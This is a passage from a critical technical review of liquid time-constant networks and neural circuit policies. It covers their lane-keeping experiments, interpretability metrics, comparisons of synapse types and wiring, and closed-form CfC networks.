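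With several synapses, the values of *wg* add up. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) proved in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* that τ stays between its value with every gate open and its value with every gate closed, which in the example means between 0.5 and 2. They also proved that, however extreme the input, the voltage cannot leave the range set by the resting voltage and the voltages the synapses pull it towards. An electrical synapse would add a fixed amount to the bottom of the fraction, so it would shorten the time constant regardless of the sending neuron's activity.

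Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, wrote the model in a more general form:

dx/dt = −(1/τ₀ + f)x + fA

Here *x* is the neuron's state, τ₀ is its time constant without input, *A* corresponds to *E*, and *f* is a function of the inputs and the other neurons' states. The time constant is τ₀ / (1 + τ₀f), which again falls from 2 to 0.5 if τ₀ is 2 and *f* rises from 0 to 1.5. An older design, the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CT-RNN), uses dx/dt = −x/τ₀ + f. Its inputs change the neuron's target but leave its time constant fixed. Hasani and colleagues describe their own model as only loosely related to biology.

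A computer has to advance these equations in small steps, and a simple method can overshoot when a neuron responds faster than the step is long. The driving network instead calculates each new voltage as follows, where Δ is the length of a step:

V(t + Δ) = [(C/Δ)V(t) + GL + wgE] / [C/Δ + G + wg]

The new voltage is a weighted average of the old voltage, the resting voltage and the voltage the synapse pulls towards, so it always stays within the range of those three. The network takes six such steps for each camera image, at 30 images a second. Because every step is differentiable, the researchers could train the network by gradient descent instead of the random search they had used for the earlier circuits.

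Each synapse has four parameters (*w*, *E* and the two that shape its gate), and each neuron has three (*C*, *G* and *L*). For 253 synapses and 19 neurons, that makes 1,069, close to the 1,065 trainable parameters that Hasani reports. This suggests that training adjusts *E*, unlike in the retrained tap-withdrawal circuit. If so, training can change the signs initially chosen by coin toss, turning an excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one.

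### Teaching the networks to keep to the road

The task was lane keeping. The researchers fitted a 2015 Toyota Prius V with a forward-facing camera, motion sensors and computer-controlled steering, and recorded people driving it. They trained the networks to predict the curvature of the human driver's path, which equals the car's rate of turning divided by its speed. They preferred curvature to steering-wheel angle because the same angle can produce different paths depending on speed, tyres and road surface. When the car drove itself, a short formula converted the predicted curvature into a steering angle.

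The researchers used two sets of recordings. About five hours came from highways, local roads and residential streets in the Boston area, in dry, wet and snowy weather. The researchers cut out lane changes, crossings and congestion. Another 94 minutes came from the private track used for the live test. (One sentence in the thesis places the 94 minutes in Boston, but the detailed description assigns them to the track.) The track is narrower than public roads and has no lane markings, and no network trained on the public roads drove well on it. The researchers therefore trained the networks for the live test only on recordings from the track.

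Hasani compared the NCP with three other networks:

- A **convolutional neural network (CNN)** from earlier work on self-driving, which steers from the current image alone. It has no memory.
- An **LSTM** with 64 units, whose internal memory can hold information over long periods.
- A **CT-RNN** with 64 neurons.

The LSTM, the CT-RNN and the NCP used the same encoder design, with five convolutional layers. The researchers trained each network end to end, from pixels to steering. They gave extra weight to bends, which are rare in the recordings, and drew semi-transparent lines across the images to imitate the shadows of trees. The networks with memory learned from 16-image sequences, each about half a second long.

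The networks were trained with different settings, which Hasani tuned informally. He found that the NCP did better with separate learning rates for its two parts. The learning rate for the NCP's encoder was a twentieth of the rate for the LSTM and CT-RNN encoders. On the track recordings, training stopped after 55 passes through the data for the NCP, 34 for the CT-RNN and 12 for the LSTM. Differences between the trained encoders may come from these settings rather than from the 19 neurons.

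### The LSTM predicted best, but the NCP drove best under noise

In the passive test, the networks predicted the human driver's path on recordings not used in their training, without controlling the car. The researchers divided the Boston data into ten equal parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard deviation across the ten tests. It also gives the error of the networks that later drove the car, measured on track recordings held back from training.

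| Network | Parameters after the encoder | Total parameters | Passive test error (Boston) | Error on held-back track data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP, 19 neurons | 1,065 | 80,485 | 3.22 ± 3.92 | 5.09 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 24,897 | 104,317 | 3.17 ± 3.85 | 3.70 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 6,273 | 85,693 | 3.43 ± 4.55 | 4.62 |
| CNN | no separate encoder | 5,068,900 | 4.28 ± 4.63 | 6.44 |

The full NCP system has about 1/63 as many parameters as the CNN and predicted better. It is only 23% smaller than the full LSTM system because the encoder holds almost 99% of the NCP system's parameters.

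The LSTM had the lowest error in the passive test, but its lead over the NCP was tiny. Hasani notes that a few large outliers dominate the errors, which explains why the standard deviations exceed the means. Differences of a few hundredths between networks therefore mean little. On the held-back track data, the LSTM was clearly ahead, and the NCP also did worse than the CT-RNN.

Hasani also tested two variants of the NCP on the Boston data, one wired at random and one fully connected. Both had errors of about 5.2, compared with 3.22 for the standard version. Their training errors were also higher, above 2 compared with 0.43. A fully connected network of LTC neurons should be able to reproduce the sparse one by setting the surplus connections to zero, so that variant probably did worse because it was hard to train. The results favour the sparse layered layout, but they are not evidence for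 the worm's particular connections, because the NCP contains none of them.

In the live test, the driver brought the car to a constant 4.47 metres per second (about 16 kilometres per hour) and handed the steering to the network for one anticlockwise lap. Whenever the car left the road, the driver steered it back and counted a crash. Each network drove five laps with clean images and two at each of three noise levels. The noise was random and independent for each pixel, with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At the highest level, its standard deviation was more than half the range from black to white.

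The NCP stayed on the road much better than the other networks as the noise increased. The LSTM had a low error on recordings but drove badly under disturbance. Hasani describes two places on the track where both the LSTM and the CNN crashed at the highest noise level while the NCP and the CT-RNN stayed on the road. He plots the crash counts but doesn't list them, and the plot's caption gives a sample size of three, which matches neither the five clean laps nor the two noisy ones.

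The ranking on recordings therefore did not predict the ranking in the car. In the car, a network's mistakes change the images it receives next and may soon lead to views that no human driver recorded, whereas recorded images stay the same whatever the network predicts. But only the live test added noise, so the two tests do not show how much of the LSTM's trouble came from this feedback and how much from noise.

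Hasani suggests that memory made the LSTM vulnerable, because following a lane requires only the last few moments of the road and an LSTM may pick up misleading connections with the more distant past. The short training sequences may also have contributed. The LSTM was trained on half-second sequences but then carried its memory through a whole lap, while an LTC neuron's state is bounded by design. The researchers were aware of this risk and limited the states of the LSTM and the CT-RNN to between −5 and 5.

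In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement of the work, Lechner calls the resistance to noise a direct consequence of the neuron model and the architecture. The live test cannot establish this, because the NCP differed from its rivals in neurons, wiring, size and training settings, and the researchers did not test a fully connected LTC network or a 19-unit LSTM in the car. Only one trained copy of each network seems to have driven, so a lucky training run could also have contributed. The test does show that this 19-neuron controller, with its encoder, could steer a real car around a familiar track despite heavy noise.

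### What the researchers saw inside the network

Hasani recorded each neuron's activity during a lap and coloured a map of the track to show it. The thesis describes five of the neurons in words. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns, while another seemed to make small corrections on the straights. The motor neuron's activity followed the car's main movements.

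These maps are easy to read, but a network with thousands of neurons would produce too many to inspect. They show only a correlation between a neuron's activity and the car's position on the track. Each bend comes once per lap, always from the same direction, so a neuron that is active at a left bend could be responding to the bend, the trees beside it or the shadows on the road.

Hasani made similar maps of the neurons' time constants, which he calls coupling sensitivity. The interneuron for left turns responded faster during left turns. The motor neuron responded more slowly in turns, which Hasani interprets as caution. The equation supports a plainer description: a longer time constant means that the neuron's incoming synapses are less open in total. This is useful to know, and an LSTM does not provide it in the same form. However, the time constant doesn't show which synapses have closed,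 whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, or whether the change in speed matters for driving. Someone could test the last of these by holding the time constant fixed and seeing whether the car drives worse.

Another method, principal component analysis, covered all the neurons together. The first component is the weighted combination of neurons that captures the most variation in their activity. It captured 92% of the variation in the NCP, compared with 83% in the CNN, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. The value of the NCP's first component also differed between bends and straight stretches.

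Hasani says that this component explains 92% of the driving profile, but the calculation covered the neurons' activity, not the steering command. The remaining 8% could still be essential for staying on the road, and Hasani finds that the second component captures the finer control. The percentage is also a poor measure of interpretability, because by that measure the CNN, with five million parameters, would be easier to understand than a 64-neuron CT-RNN.

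The 92% figure may count against the idea that each cell has its own role. One combination can capture that much of the variation only if a few neurons with large swings dominate the calculation, or if most of the neurons rise and fall together or in opposition. In the second case, the neurons would differ mainly in small fluctuations.

The best-known pictures from the project are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the camera image that most affect a network. The method averages the outputs of the last convolutional layer into a single map. It then enlarges the map, multiplies it by the average map of the layer before, and repeats this back to the first layer. The areas that stay bright are those to which every layer responded strongly.

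The NCP system's maps highlight the road near the horizon. The CNN's maps highlight the roadsides, as do most of the LSTM's, though the LSTM's maps change greatly with the light. The CT-RNN's maps are inconsistent. Hasani also compared maps of the same 200 images with and without noise, using a standard index of image similarity, and the NCP system's maps changed the least.

These maps describe the convolutional encoder, not the 19 neurons. The calculation uses only the outputs of the convolutional layers, so deleting the 19 neurons after training would not change the maps. The two parts learned together, so the neurons influenced the encoder during training, as did the encoder's much lower learning rate. The maps cannot show which of the highlighted areas the 19 neurons use.

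Hasani calls the maps the network's "learned causal structure". A causal test would involve covering the horizon in the images and checking whether the steering changes, then doing the same for the roadsides. In IST Austria's announcement, Hasani says the network focuses on the kerbside and the horizon, which he calls highly desirable, but the thesis treats attention to the roadside as a weakness of the CNN and the LSTM.

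### The claim that every cell has an identifiable role

In the same announcement, Hasani says that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The thesis similarly claims that every cell can be interpreted immediately. *C. Elegans inspires self-driving cars*, a comment in the journal that published the driving paper, says more cautiously that compact controllers could help improve interpretability and robustness.

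The evidence supports a weaker claim. Anyone can print the whole 19-neuron diagram and watch every neuron during a lap, and a person can describe the activity of several neurons in a few words. The researchers published activity maps for all the neurons, but these maps don't establish what role each neuron plays. Establishing a neuron's role "at any driving decision" would require explaining why the car turned as it did at a given moment and what would have happened if the neuron had behaved differently. The published displays don't test this. Even a complete account of the 19 neurons would begin with 32 features whose meaning depends on the encoder, so it could not explain why the car treated a shadow as the edge of the road.

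Hasani's own definition of interpretability also requires causality, meaning how changes to a network's parts alter its decisions. In another chapter of the thesis, he predicts which cells of an LSTM matter most, then tests the predictions by removing cells. The chapter on driving reports no such test for the NCP, although it would have been easy with only 19 neurons to silence individually and 171 pairs. If the interneuron that is active during left turns helps produce them, holding it at its resting value should make the car turn left less sharply and leave its right turns mostly unchanged. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) later reported an experiment closer to this, using decision trees to interpret the neurons of a driving network and removing some neurons to see how the driving changed.

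## Measuring whether the small networks are interpretable, 2023–2025

In the 2020 driving work, researchers judged what single neurons did mostly by looking at coloured maps of their activity. Such maps are a poor way to compare networks, because an observer who looks long enough can find a plausible role for a neuron in almost any network. Members of the same group therefore developed interpretability scores, which they used to compare NCPs with other small networks and later to separate the effect of the wiring from that of the neuron model.

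### Describing a neuron by the situations it responds to

The most detailed scores come from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, which also circulates under the title *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*. The idea is that a neuron is easy to interpret if a few simple conditions on the robot's situation account for its response. The method works as follows:

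1. Let the trained network control the robot. At every time step, record each neuron's response and the robot's true state, such as a pendulum's angle and speed of rotation.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts the response from the state. At each branching point, the tree compares one measurement with a threshold. Each end point gives a predicted response.
3. Treat each path from the top of the tree to an end point as one behaviour.
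4. Fit a second tree that works backwards, from the neuron's response to the path. This one is for use on a real robot, where the true state may be unknown.

In an NCP that controlled a pendulum, one neuron had only two paths, one for angular velocities below 0.33 and one for those above. Another neuron had five paths. One of these applied when the angular velocity was above 0.44 and the angle was between −1.31 and 1.44 radians, meaning the pendulum was swinging clockwise and was within about 80 degrees of upright.

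Wang and colleagues keep the trees small, with at most three levels of branching, and require each path to cover at least 10% of the recorded moments. A neuron that matters only in rare emergencies therefore cannot get its own path. They also choose which measurements a tree may use. For driving, they allowed six, including speed, the curvature of the road and the car's distance from the centre of the lane. If a neuron responds to roadside trees, the method will describe it using whichever permitted measurement varies with them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen measurements may not be enough to capture what a network has learned, and that their decision trees use single moments rather than sequences.

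### Three scores

The first score, **response variance**, measures how consistently a neuron responds within each behaviour. For each path, the neuron's responses at all the moments when the path applies are scaled by the neuron's range, and their variance is calculated. The score is the average of these variances over paths and neurons. A low value means that a neuron responds in much the same way whenever the same conditions hold.

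The second, the **mutual information gap**, measures whether each behaviour has one neuron that stands out. Mutual information, written I(z; P), is the amount by which knowing a neuron's response z reduces the uncertainty about whether behaviour P is under way. The entropy H(P) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the neuron. Without a correction described below, the gap for one behaviour is:

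gap = [I(z₁; P) − I(z₂; P)] / H(P)

Here z₁ is the response of the neuron that carries the most information about P, and z₂ is the response of the neuron that carries the second most. The network's score is the average over all behaviours found in the neurons' trees.

Suppose a pendulum leans left half the time and neuron A is active exactly when it does. There is then 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the pendulum leans left, and knowing A's response removes all of it. If neuron B responds to something unrelated, knowing its response removes none, and the gap is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If B's response matches the lean 89% of the time, it removes about 0.5 bits and the gap falls to about 0.5. If B is an exact copy of A, the gap is 0.

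The correction deals with behaviours that overlap. A neuron that tracks "moving forward fast" automatically carries some information about "moving forward slowly", because the two cannot happen together, and Wang and colleagues did not want to count this against it. In practice they replace I(z₂; P) with the larger of 0 and I(z₂; P) − I(P; P₂), where P₂ is the behaviour that the second neuron tracks best. (The published formula for the gap lacks a pair of brackets, but the appendix makes the intended calculation clear.)

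With this correction, if B is a copy of A, the behaviour B tracks best is also the leftward lean, so I(P; P₂) is 1 bit and B's corrected information is 0. The gap is then 1, the same as if B had nothing to do with the lean. If the researchers' code follows the published formula, the score drops only when a neuron carries extra information about behaviours other than its main one, so the gap can be high even when several neurons do the same job.

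**Modularity** turns the comparison around and measures whether each neuron has one behaviour that stands out. For a single neuron with response z, it is:

modularity = 1 − Σ I(z; Pₖ)² / [(K − 1) × I(z; P*)²]

P* is the behaviour the neuron tracks best, K is the number of behaviours, and the sum runs over all the other behaviours, with the same correction as before. Squaring and averaging push the values towards 1. A neuron that responds equally to two of 21 behaviours, and to no others, still scores 0.95. Nearly all the published values lie between 0.91 and 0.99, so small differences are hard to interpret.

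### Six designs on three tasks

Wang and colleagues trained six kinds of network to swing up and balance a pendulum, control HalfCheetah (the simulated runner that the retrained tap-withdrawal circuit also controlled) and steer a simulated car from camera images. The networks were the NCP, the LSTM, a plain feed-forward network, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), an ODE-RNN (a recurrent network whose state follows a learned differential equation) and a densely wired CfC (a faster approximation of LTC neurons).

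The table gives the gap, for which higher is better, and the average number of paths per neuron, for which lower is simpler.

| Network | Gap, pendulum | Gap, HalfCheetah | Gap, driving | Paths, pendulum | Paths, HalfCheetah | Paths, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| Feed-forward | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 | 5.00 | 5.66 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 3.88 |
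| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 | 4.75 | 5.62 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 4.90 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 4.70 | 5.94 | 5.50 |

The NCP has the largest gap in all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, its lead over the ODE-RNN is little more than one standard error across five training runs, so it could be luck. Its explanations there are also shorter, with 3.9 paths per neuron compared with at least 5.6 for every other design, and that difference is too large to be luck. Its lead in the gap is largest in driving, but Wang and colleagues give no spread for those results, which suggests that they trained only one network of each kind.

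Results on the other measures are more mixed. The LSTM has the lowest response variance on the pendulum task. In driving, the LSTM and the GRU both have higher modularity than the NCP, and the GRU has the simplest trees. Across three scores and three measures of explanation size in each task, the NCP comes first in 13 of 18 comparisons.

The NCP's modularity lead on the pendulum is also doubtful. The main results give 0.955 for the NCP and 0.910 for the GRU, but an appendix that repeats the calculation with apparently identical settings gives 0.9551 and 0.9550. The same appendix compares five settings for the trees. The NCP has the largest gap on the pendulum with four of them, but the feed-forward network has a larger one (0.380 against 0.343) when each path must cover at least 20% of the data.

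The NCP achieved these scores without a clear loss in performance. It earned the highest average reward on HalfCheetah, 5,823, and drove the whole simulated route without crashing. On the pendulum it did somewhat worse than most of the other models, but its results varied widely between runs. The ODE-RNN covered only 42% of the driving route before crashing, so its driving scores are those of a controller that failed to learn the task.

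Wang and colleagues scored only the command neurons in the NCP, the last layer before the output in the feed-forward network, and the recurrent state in the other designs. They gave every design except the NCP an extra layer the size of the NCP's interneuron layer, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, the scores cover only 8 of the driving NCP's 30 neurons, leaving out 20 interneurons and 2 motor neurons, and they cover none of the encoder.

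Results from a much larger network cast further doubt on two of the interpretability scores. Wang and colleagues applied their method to 128 units of a Decision Transformer, a controller that is based on the design used in large language models and scores about 10,000 on HalfCheetah. Its response variance (0.007) and modularity (0.981) were both slightly better than the NCP's, but its gap (0.167) was lower. Few people would call such a network easier to understand than one with ten command neurons, so variance and modularity are poor measures of how hard the whole network is to understand.

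### From the scores to people

A score for interpretability is useful only if people understand high-scoring networks better. Wang and colleagues approached this indirectly, through the size of the explanations. They relied on *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), in which Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people sets of if-then rules and varied the number of rules, the number of terms in a rule and the number of "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that may recur throughout the set. Wang and colleagues report that these numbers were closely related to people's response times and satisfaction.

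Of the scores, the gap correlated most strongly with explanation size. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and each measure of size. Signs are set so that a positive number always means better scores go with simpler explanations.

| Score | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Response variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
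| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

Variance had no useful relation to explanation size on the pendulum but did about as well as the gap on HalfCheetah. Modularity was weakly related to explanation size on every task. The driving correlations look the strongest, but they come from only six networks, too few for a correlation of 0.77 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

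The gap and the explanation sizes both come from the same trees, so they could agree even if neither has much to do with human understanding. Wang and colleagues also defined a "chunk" differently from the 2019 study, counting new symbols in the rules rather than recurring combinations of conditions.

In a small test with people, ten participants saw what the car's camera saw, along with rules extracted from a network's neurons, and chose which of two steering angles the network would produce. One was the network's real output and the other pointed the opposite way. Participants were right 64.8% of the time for NCPs and 60.3% for the other networks, a difference that could be due to chance with so few people. They marked the rules as unhelpful for 3% of the questions about NCPs, compared with 19% of those about the other networks.

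Participants may have scored above 50% without help from the rules, because they could see the road and guess that a competent controller would steer left at a left bend. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take accuracy above 50% as a sign that the rules helped. They did not include a group that saw the same images without any rules, which would have shown how much the rules improved accuracy. The study is therefore better evidence that people like the NCP's shorter rules than that the rules help them predict what the car will do.

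The translation from neurons to rules is also unreliable. When the second tree inferred the robot's situation from the response of an NCP neuron alone, its accuracy was 0.47 on the pendulum, 0.59 on HalfCheetah and 0.60 in driving, and the other designs mostly did worse.

Some of the individual descriptions are better supported. One command neuron in the HalfCheetah NCP had a path that seemed to mark a foot touching down too early and another that seemed to mark the start of a forward flip. After the early touchdowns, the runner's reward in the next time step was 5.4, compared with 6.2 at other times. After the start of a flip, the reward was higher at first (7.1 against 5.4) and much lower three steps later (5.0 against 6.7), as expected if the body lurches forward and then lands badly. A monitor could use such a neuron as a warning signal, whether or not the neuron causes the stumble. Wang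 and colleagues also removed single neurons from the driving network, and the three whose trees suggested that they mattered little were indeed nearly dispensable.

### Wiring or synapses?

An NCP differs from an ordinary recurrent network in its sparse layers and its LTC neurons, and Wang and colleagues changed both at once in their comparison. Of their alternatives, the CfC is the closest to a densely wired LTC network, and it had one of the smallest gaps in driving. This is only weak evidence that the wiring mattered, because a CfC is not an LTC network.

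Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, separated the two. They showed that with only electrical synapses, the equations reduce to a CT-RNN, the older design with fixed time constants. The match is loose because a real electrical synapse carries current in both directions, while a CT-RNN's connections run one way. They trained both kinds of neuron in both kinds of wiring to follow a road from camera images, using recordings from summer and winter. They tested the networks in VISTA, a simulator that creates new camera views from real recordings as the car moves.

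Each network drove 125 times in each condition. The table gives the share of drives that left the road when the researchers added strong noise to the images (variance 0.2). It also gives the correlation between neural activity and the road, calculated as the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the car's path, averaged over the neurons.

| Synapses and wiring | Neurons | Parameters | Crashes, summer | Crashes, winter | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter |
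|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, NCP | 19 | 1,833 | 11% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Chemical, fully connected | 19 | 6,365 | 18% | 2% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Electrical, NCP | 19 | 482 | 20% | 8% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Electrical, NCP | 64 | 1,828 | 5% | 3% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Electrical, fully connected | 64 | 8,320 | 68% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

With clean images or weaker noise, only the fully connected electrical network crashed. It left the road in 2% of winter drives even without noise.

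NCP wiring made a large difference in networks with electrical synapses. Comparing the summer correlations of 0.65 with it and 0.40 without it somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the NCP network has 19 neurons and the other has 64. When both have 64 neurons, the correlation is 0.57 with NCP wiring and 0.40 without it, and the crash rate under strong summer noise is 5% with it and 68% without it. The sparse network has less than a quarter as many parameters, so its advantage does not come from greater capacity.

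For networks with chemical synapses, the wiring hardly mattered. The fully connected version matched the NCP's correlation in summer and exceeded it in winter. It crashed in 18% of drives, compared with 11% for the NCP, but with 125 drives each, that is not a clear difference. The 2020 experiments had not settled whether the wiring mattered, because no fully connected LTC network drove the car.

The effect of synapse type on driving is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. With the same 19-neuron NCP wiring, chemical synapses led to fewer crashes than electrical ones, but they have four parameters each instead of one. When Farsang and colleagues enlarged the electrical network to match the chemical one's parameter count, it crashed less often than the chemical network in summer and slightly more often in winter.

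Smoothness was measured as the largest change in the steering prediction between consecutive time steps. The chemical NCP was among the smoothest, at 0.0081 in summer and 0.0087 in winter without noise, while the electrical NCP with 19 neurons reached 0.0107 and 0.0150. The fully connected electrical network was as smooth as any in summer, at 0.0076, but it drove by far the worst, so smooth steering alone does not show that a network drives well.

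### Dense networks that score as well

If a fully connected LTC network scores as well as an NCP, then sparse wiring like the worm's isn't necessary for this kind of interpretability. Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu, who were part of the group, followed this up in *Liquid Resistance Liquid Capacitance Networks* (2024) with a new neuron model whose capacitance also varies with its input. The input therefore changes the time constant through both the synapses' gates and the capacitance. This reduced the oscillations in an LTC network's steering and removed the need for six small calculation steps per image, which cut the time for one pass through the training data from about 10 minutes to 4.

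Farsang and Grosu (2026) compared nine neuron models in fully connected networks of 19 neurons, again measuring how closely neural activity followed the road. Their paper, *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, followed a short 2025 presentation, *Liquid Capacitance-Extended Neural Circuits*. The version of the new model with a separate gate for each synapse scored 0.65 in summer and 0.77 in winter. The LSTM scored 0.45 and 0.43, although it predicted human steering almost as accurately. Farsang and Grosu credit the combination of varying resistance and varying capacitance, but the plain LTC network, whose capacitance is fixed, had the highest summer score, 0.67. Varying capacitance without varying resistance helped much less. The chemical synapse therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

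These results also include a fully connected CT-RNN with 19 neurons, which the 2024 comparison lacked. It scored 0.39 in summer and 0.32 in winter, almost the same as the earlier 64-neuron version. So for electrical synapses, NCP wiring still helps when both networks have 19 neurons.

Farsang and Grosu report that the LSTM and similar networks became less interpretable when given more neurons to match the new model's parameter count. They suggest that having few neurons forces each one to learn something more meaningful, and they limited every network to 19 for this reason. They may be right, but this means they chose the size with the interpretability results in mind.

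The correlation is a weak test of interpretability. Farsang and Grosu calculated it against the network's own steering output, which follows the road when the network drives well. A neuron therefore scores highly by resembling that output. A network of 19 neurons that all copied the steering command would score a perfect 1, even though the copies would not show how the network arrived at the command. A neuron that cleanly tracked the car's speed would be easy to interpret but would lower the average. The mutual information gap was meant to favour neurons with different roles, while this correlation is highest when they all do the same thing, so an NCP's good scores on both do not confirm the same property.

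The people who developed the networks also did most of this grading. Two of the five researchers who produced the tree-based scores, Hasani and Daniela Rus, helped to design the NCP, as did four of the six who carried out the synapse comparison. They published results that count against the need for sparse wiring, so there is no sign that they hid unfavourable findings. But whoever does the grading has to choose which layer to score, which measurements a tree may use and how many neurons each network gets, and those choices can favour a design that its inventors know well.

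### Decision trees as controllers

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) built controllers that are decision trees from the start, rather than extracting trees from networks afterwards. In these Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), each branching point compares one measurement with a threshold, and each end point holds a short formula for the action. In a tree that lands a simulated spacecraft, one path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. That path sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2.

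An ICCT's rules are the controller, whereas the trees that Wang and colleagues fitted to neurons only approximate what those neurons do. Such approximations can go badly wrong. Paleja and colleagues also trained trees with gradual branches and converted them to yes-or-no branches afterwards. On a lane-keeping task, the conversion reduced the average score from 465 to −43,526. ICCTs avoid this problem because their training already uses yes-or-no branches.

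On several tasks, the trees lost little performance compared with neural networks. The most accurate ICCT scored 477 on lane keeping with 253 parameters, while a neural network with 69,377 parameters scored 478. The paper's headline advantage of up to 33% over neural networks comes from a simulated multi-lane ring road, and compares the best tree's score of 1,281 with the average of three networks, one of them very small. The best of these networks scored 1,240, so the tree beat it by about 3%.

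Paleja and colleagues then asked 34 people to work with the controllers. The participants rated the ICCT as easier to simulate (to work out what it would do), quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. This study was larger than the ten-person study of NCP rules, and its participants rated the controller itself rather than an approximate description of it. It doesn't show how people would rate an NCP, because the neural networks in the paper's performance comparison were ordinary feed-forward ones.

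*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which introduced ICCTs, acknowledges that users will struggle to read large trees, although experts can still verify them. It also describes the relation between a tree's depth, the complexity of its formulas and its interpretability as unclear. ICCTs had easier inputs than the driving NCPs. For lane keeping, the tree received 12 ready-made measurements, such as the car's heading and its position in the lane, while an NCP received a camera image. A tree that drove by camera would need an encoder too, and its rules would then refer to learned features that someone would first have to interpret.

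## Harder tasks and what small networks needed to do them, 2021–2026

After 2020, researchers used small networks for harder tasks, such as flying a drone through unfamiliar places and moving objects with a robot arm. They kept the number of neurons low but enlarged the trained parts around those neurons, made each neuron more complicated, or both.

### Where the driving system's parameters are

In the 2020 driving system, the 19 neurons had 1,065 trainable parameters and the encoder had 79,420. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021) built similar systems for another car, with an encoder almost three times as large. The table includes the closed-form network (CfC) they introduced in that paper.

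| Network | Parameters in the encoder | Parameters after the encoder | Share after the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 226,644 | 6,495 | 2.8% |
| CfC | 226,644 | 4,184 | 1.8% |
| LSTM | 226,644 | 33,089 | 12.7% |

The NCP probably has fewer parameters than the reported 6,495. If each of its 19 neurons could receive signals from every neuron, including itself, and from 64 image features, it would have 19 × (19 + 64) = 1,577 synapses. With four parameters per synapse and three per neuron, the total would be 6,365 parameters, the number Farsang and colleagues report for their fully connected network. A scale and an offset for each feature and for the single output would add 130, giving 6,495. Hasani and colleagues therefore seem to have counted every possible synapse, including those the sparse wiring switches off. Farsang and colleagues' sparse version has only 444 synapses and 1,833 parameters.

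On any of these counts, the encoder holds at least 97% of the NCP system's parameters. This matters for interpretation because training adjusts the encoder and the neurons together, so either could end up computing the steering. The encoder might compute it and output the result as one of its features, which the neurons would then only smooth. Or the encoder might output the positions of the road's edges, and the neurons would compute the steering from those. The wiring diagram would be the same in both cases, and a person could watch all 19 neurons in both. But in the first case, a complete account of the neurons would miss the reason for a turn. Researchers could check for this by fitting a linear formula that predicts the steering from the features. If the formula did almost as well as the whole system, the neurons would be adding little.

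### Replacing the solver with a formula

An LTC network is slow because a computer has to advance its differential equations in small steps. Hasani and colleagues looked for a formula that gives a neuron's state at any time directly. They started from the LTC equation, with *w* for the leak rate 1/τ₀:

dx/dt = −(w + f)x + fA

They added a term wA to make the equation solvable:

dx/dt = −(w + f)(x − A)

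For one neuron with one input and no connection to itself, the exact solution is:

x(t) = A + (x₀ − A) exp(−wt − F)

Here x₀ is the starting state and *F* is the total of *f* since the start. *F* depends on the whole history of the input, so they replaced exp(−F) with f(−I) exp(−f(I)t), which needs only the current input *I*.

The result matches an LTC neuron less closely than the name "closed-form" suggests. In the original equation, a constant input moves the neuron towards fA/(w + f), which depends on the input. With the added term, the neuron always moves towards *A*, and the input changes only its speed. Hasani and colleagues also proved that the error from their replacement is at most |x₀ − A| exp(−wt), which shrinks with time. This guarantee is weak, because a formula that always gave *A* would satisfy it too. More persuasively, when they put the parameters of the trained 19-neuron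 driving network into the formula, it reproduced the output neuron's activity with a mean squared error of 0.006.

The network that people actually use, the CfC, departs further from the original equation because the formula was hard to train. Its state is:

x(t) = σ(−ft) g + [1 − σ(−ft)] h

In this version, *f*, *g* and *h* are the outputs of three trained networks that share their first layers, *t* is the elapsed time, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The state is a mixture of *g* and *h*, and *f* controls how quickly the mixture changes. If *g* = 0 and *h* = 1, the state starts at 0.5. After one unit of time, it reaches 0.88 if *f* = 2 and 0.62 if *f* = 0.5.

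CfCs were faster than LTC networks and often much more accurate:

| Task and measure | LTC | CfC | Minutes per training pass, LTC | Minutes per training pass, CfC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying irregularly timed bit sequences, accuracy | 49.1% | 99.4% | 2.67 | 0.75 |
| Predicting deaths in intensive care, AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.648 | 0.839 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
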